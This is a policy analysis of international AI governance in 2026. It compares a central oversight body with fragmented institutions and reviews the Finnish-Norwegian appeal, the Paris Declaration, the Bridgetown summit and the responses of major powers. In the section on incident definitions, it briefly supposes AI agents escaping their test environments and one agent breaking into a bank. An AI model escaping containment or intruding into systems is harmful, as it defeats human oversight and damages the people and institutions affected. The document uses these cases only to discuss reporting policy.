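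The UN Panel belongs to a universal organisation but still publishes promptly, because it needs no government's approval to do so. A central body whose staff could test models or issue warnings without a vote might therefore work quickly once it existed, even if governments took years to negotiate its powers.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects to spending those years at all. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that companies can carry on undisturbed while governments negotiate, and that the European Union and the United States could hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking. This is a good reason to enforce existing law now but a weaker reason not to negotiate, because a country with no leading developers and a small market can't achieve much through its own courts.

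Cihon and colleagues also worried that central institutions are brittle. Companies can lobby one body more cheaply than ten, and an ineffective body that survives can make it harder to set up a better one. They suggested expiry dates and regular renegotiation as partial remedies. Expiry dates also give opponents an opportunity to weaken a body, a risk the UN Panel will face in 2029, when all its members need replacing.

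A central body has more difficulty escaping the trade-off between breadth and depth, discussed earlier with the ceiling model, because it is supposed to be both universal and strong. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left, but the obligations stayed light for everyone else.

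A comparison of two texts from 2026 is also evidence against a central body. The 86 states that backed the New Delhi declaration in February made no concrete commitment to regulate. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which began with nine governments, is more specific. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training.

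Nine companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Companies can accept commitments that their government will not, which complicates the earlier estimates of coverage, since those assumed that a text without the United States left out American development. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories, and the American government could still order a signatory to break its promises.

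### Forum shopping and coordination

Forum shopping has sometimes produced agreements that a single body would have blocked. Campaigners against landmines left stalled talks in the 1990s and obtained a ban through a separate treaty. Powerful states have also used forum shopping to avoid rules they dislike, and Cihon and colleagues noted that the United States had led most of the successful moves between forums.

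At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the American official Jacob Helberg offered partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to a global framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A central body could discourage such alternatives only if the United States joined it and had reasons to stay; otherwise it would be one more forum to choose from.

To judge coordination, Cihon and colleagues proposed watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without central direction. Serious contradictions are still rare, mainly because the bodies have made so few binding rules. Cooperation has improved somewhat. The Paris signatories said they were building on the G7's Hiroshima Process and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and wanted to use the existing network of safety institutes instead of founding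 another.

Several bodies have also moved at the same time to fill one important gap, the lack of international incident reporting. By late November 2026 the OECD, the Paris signatories, and the United States and China together had separate plans for it, and Guterres had proposed another. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by the UN's advisory body, warned that poor coordination could split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". It also found coordination lacking inside the UN, so moving the work there would not automatically solve the problem.

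### The best case for each side

A system of many bodies can keep working when one member refuses to cooperate, even if that member is the most powerful state. The United States rejected a Canadian and French proposal for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI. Since January 2025, the United States has refused to sign a summit statement, declined to back the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel. The work continued each time, and American officials still took part in other bodies. Any of these disputes might have stopped all work in a single organisation that decided by consensus.

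Separate bodies can also try different methods. After a year, the OECD redesigned its questionnaire for developers, and this did not require the Council of Europe to reopen a treaty. The first version would have been much harder to correct if governments had written it into the rules of a world organisation.

The American government adds an argument about liberty. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios said that bureaucracies acting in the name of safety "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance*. He also thought a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. These are reasonable worries about a body that could license or forbid models, but they apply much less to one that only compares test results.

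The best argument for a central body is that it could verify developers' safety claims. If an American developer and a Chinese developer each claim that their model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, neither government will want to rely on tests by the other's agencies or let the other's inspectors into its data centres. A neutral body could apply the same test to both models and tell each side only the result. Many separate bodies could each publish a standard, but developers would be unlikely to give all of them access to their most sensitive work.

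Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that states have declared their nuclear material accurately and not diverted it to weapons. The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the agency in the 1950s, during an arms race.

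In another respect it is discouraging, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept limited inspections voluntarily. A similar bargain on AI would place the strictest checks on countries that do not build the most capable models. Uranium is also easier to track than software, which anyone with access can copy. Large data centres are more like nuclear plants in this respect, and Cihon and colleagues mentioned computing hardware as a subject a central body could cover by itself.

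The argument for centralisation therefore seems strong for verifying a few dangerous capabilities but fairly weak for most other work on AI. For example, a world body has no obvious advantage in advising schools on chatbots.

### Rivals with no shared regime

A more basic objection is that a central body would have no single subject to govern. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) separates two kinds of highly capable AI. Companies sell the first to the public, subject to scrutiny from regulators and customers. States develop the second in secret for defence and intelligence, and judge it by whether it outperforms an adversary's system. Max expects governance to fragment along this line, with cooperation on technical standards for commercial systems and an arms race in state systems.

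If that is right, a central body would lack authority over the systems that states consider most important to their survival. Cihon and colleagues had raised a related possibility, that the problem is "not structural, but geopolitical". The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank became powerful with American support, and may simply have formalized American power. There is no reason to expect a body that the United States opposes to become as powerful.

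One reply draws on Max's own argument that cooperation on commercial systems can continue during a strategic rivalry. If that is right, a central body could start with those systems and exclude military ones. It would still have much to do, because most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved commercial developers' models.

However, the two kinds overlap. The models that the American government restricted in June on national security grounds were commercial products. Max recognises that states can make commercial technology strategic through export controls, and expects governments to fight over the boundary. The main historical example also offers limited reassurance. Max draws on research into trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia, which survived years of political crisis, but most of those links did not survive the full-scale invasion of Ukraine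 in 2022.

The IAEA's history also suggests that rivals can share a regime without trusting each other if both fear the same third party. The American and Soviet governments kept their own nuclear weapons but agreed that other countries should not get them. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. This regime would be much narrower than most advocates of a central body want, and it would do little to limit the AI race between the two countries.

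### What governments proposed in late 2026

Finland and Norway launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
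- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The official list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Thirteen states belong to the OECD: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The other seven are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and Kazakhstan had signed the agreement for China's new organisation two months earlier, so signing it evidently did not stop governments from supporting a UN body.

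The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were absent. Press reports differ on France, but it was not on this list either. By the Bridgetown summit, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, 12 more states than in September, and France could be one of them. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French version of the Paris Declaration, at least praises the appeal, including the Finnish and Norwegian text among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation.

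Thresholds are the most interesting and least developed part of the appeal. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the appeal does not specify them. Governments would have to agree on which capabilities count and how to measure them. Someone would then have to tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold, and in most cases only the developer or its home government would know.

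Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day. He then made a broader proposal at a special summit on AI safety on 23 November, which he hosted in Bridgetown with Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley. He asked governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models.

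Gill explained that the framework would be a structure within which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. He told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the aim was to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". So Guterres was asking for much less centralisation than Finland and Norway were.

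| Text | Backers at launch | Latest count (November 2026) | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | 32 states and the Commission | Exploring an international institution |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | 9 governments and 9 companies | 18 leaders and 11 companies, by Macron's count | Common evaluation methods, a shared repository and aligned incident reporting |
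| Bridgetown appeal, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados's prime minister | No list of supporters | Talks on a multilateral risk framework |

None of the three is binding. The Bridgetown hosts published an appeal in their own names because they had not planned to negotiate an outcome. Guterres also wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI capacity, but Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the hosts' statement. His successor will have to seek both the money and the framework. The one-year deadline falls soon after the General Assembly begins its review of the Global Digital Compact, so governments will have an obvious occasion to take up the proposal or let it lapse.

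### The responses

The United States rejected the idea of a central institution two days after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. In the Security Council, Kratsios accepted international dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US rejects globalist AI controls at UN Security Council*.

President Trump was equally firm four days before Bridgetown, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He also said in the speech that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The UN still expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown, so the administration seems willing to attend such meetings as long as they decide nothing.

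China's position is less clear. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), it is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This is consistent with its earlier preference for the UN as the main channel. But China did not sign the September appeal at its launch, and the UN expected it to send experts rather than ministers to Bridgetown. After the summit, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either Washington or Beijing. China risks little by supporting UN oversight in general while American opposition keeps anyone from drafting the details.

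Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration but were not on the September list. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Japan's Sanae Takaichi wanted closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Both governments apparently prefer cooperation between national institutes to a new authority above them.

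The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore's Lawrence Wong defended signing the September appeal by saying that the risks cross borders, and that he wanted practical ways to involve more countries. Mint's opinion column *With China and the US locked in an AI race* had argued in February that middle powers should act without waiting for those two countries, because each can use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. The signatories have now partly done this. But the 20 original states have little of the world's computing power, so it is easier for them to design an institution than to give it anything to inspect.

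### Links short of a central body

Shared incident definitions would be the easiest link to make between the bodies. Suppose ten AI agents escape from their test environments in a year and two do damage outside. A country that counts only the escapes that cause damage will report two incidents, while a country that counts every escape will report ten. The OECD's work on a common framework could remove this difference, and the Paris signatories have agreed that aligning their classifications is valuable.

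States outside the group can adopt the definitions without joining. They would need an office to receive the reports and people who can recognise an incident, which many poor countries lack. The group also needs information from the states where developers are based. If an American company's agent broke into a bank in Barbados, the bank could report the damage, but only the company would have the records showing what the agent had tried to do. Without a duty to share such records, governments could classify incidents the same way and still not learn what caused them.

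AI safety institutes would avoid a lot of duplicated work if they accepted each other's test results. If the ten founding members of their network each tested the same 20 models, they would carry out 200 evaluations, compared with 20 if they divided the models among themselves. Some repetition is worth keeping, because a second institute may catch what the first one missed.

When leaders agreed in Seoul in 2024 to create the network, the UK government said members would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The Paris Declaration would extend this sharing to outsiders through a public repository, which could include testing methods and results. The repository would exclude the most worrying results because they are sensitive.

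Countries outside the network would mainly have to decide whose tests to trust, though they might also need to do some testing themselves. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language, so a ministry in Barbados or Kenya could not rely on a British result alone. It could use the British method and translate the questions, which costs far less than starting from scratch. The network would need access to the models, which for many of the most capable ones depends on the cooperation of American companies and, increasingly, American security agencies.

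**Formal cooperation between the OECD and the UN** would link the OECD, which has more technical staff working on AI policy, with the UN, which has universal membership. The two organisations announced closer collaboration on AI in September 2024, but neither gained a role in the other's decisions. A stronger arrangement could let the UN Panel routinely use OECD incident data and let every UN member comment before the OECD revises its definitions.

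Governments outside the OECD would have to accept a starting text that others wrote, and they would probably ask for a real say in later versions, which adherents now lack. China might well refuse to treat any OECD text as a world standard. The OECD's own members would also have to agree, and the United States could object. Secretariat staff can do some of the work without a vote, though. Cihon and colleagues observed that requests and communication between secretariats often produce coordination that no treaty requires.

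**Small agreements that open to more states later** do not need universal consent at the start. Cihon and colleagues thought such "critical mass" agreements might combine breadth and depth better than a single package. Governments could negotiate separate texts on testing, liability and limits on use, so a major power could join one without accepting the rest. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes something similar for the UN: a single roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out.

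The recent texts have gained supporters quickly. The number of leaders supporting the Paris Declaration doubled in two weeks. Norway, which is outside the G7, sent a delegation to Tokyo to meet the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to the Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*. But these governments joined voluntary texts that required little of them. The research on enlargement suggests that a stricter agreement would probably have to offer newcomers some reward.

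Macron's idea of linking the Paris principles to market access would give companies, at least, a reason to follow them. The European Union could hurt companies that didn't meet such a condition, so American developers would have to take it seriously whatever their government thought of the principles. The Trump administration would probably treat it as a trade barrier.

Mottley suggested that governments buy AI products only on the condition that they can shut them off. A seller could accept these terms without permission from the US or Chinese government, but it could also decide that Barbados was too small a market to be worth it. It would have more reason to accept if Caribbean governments bought together.
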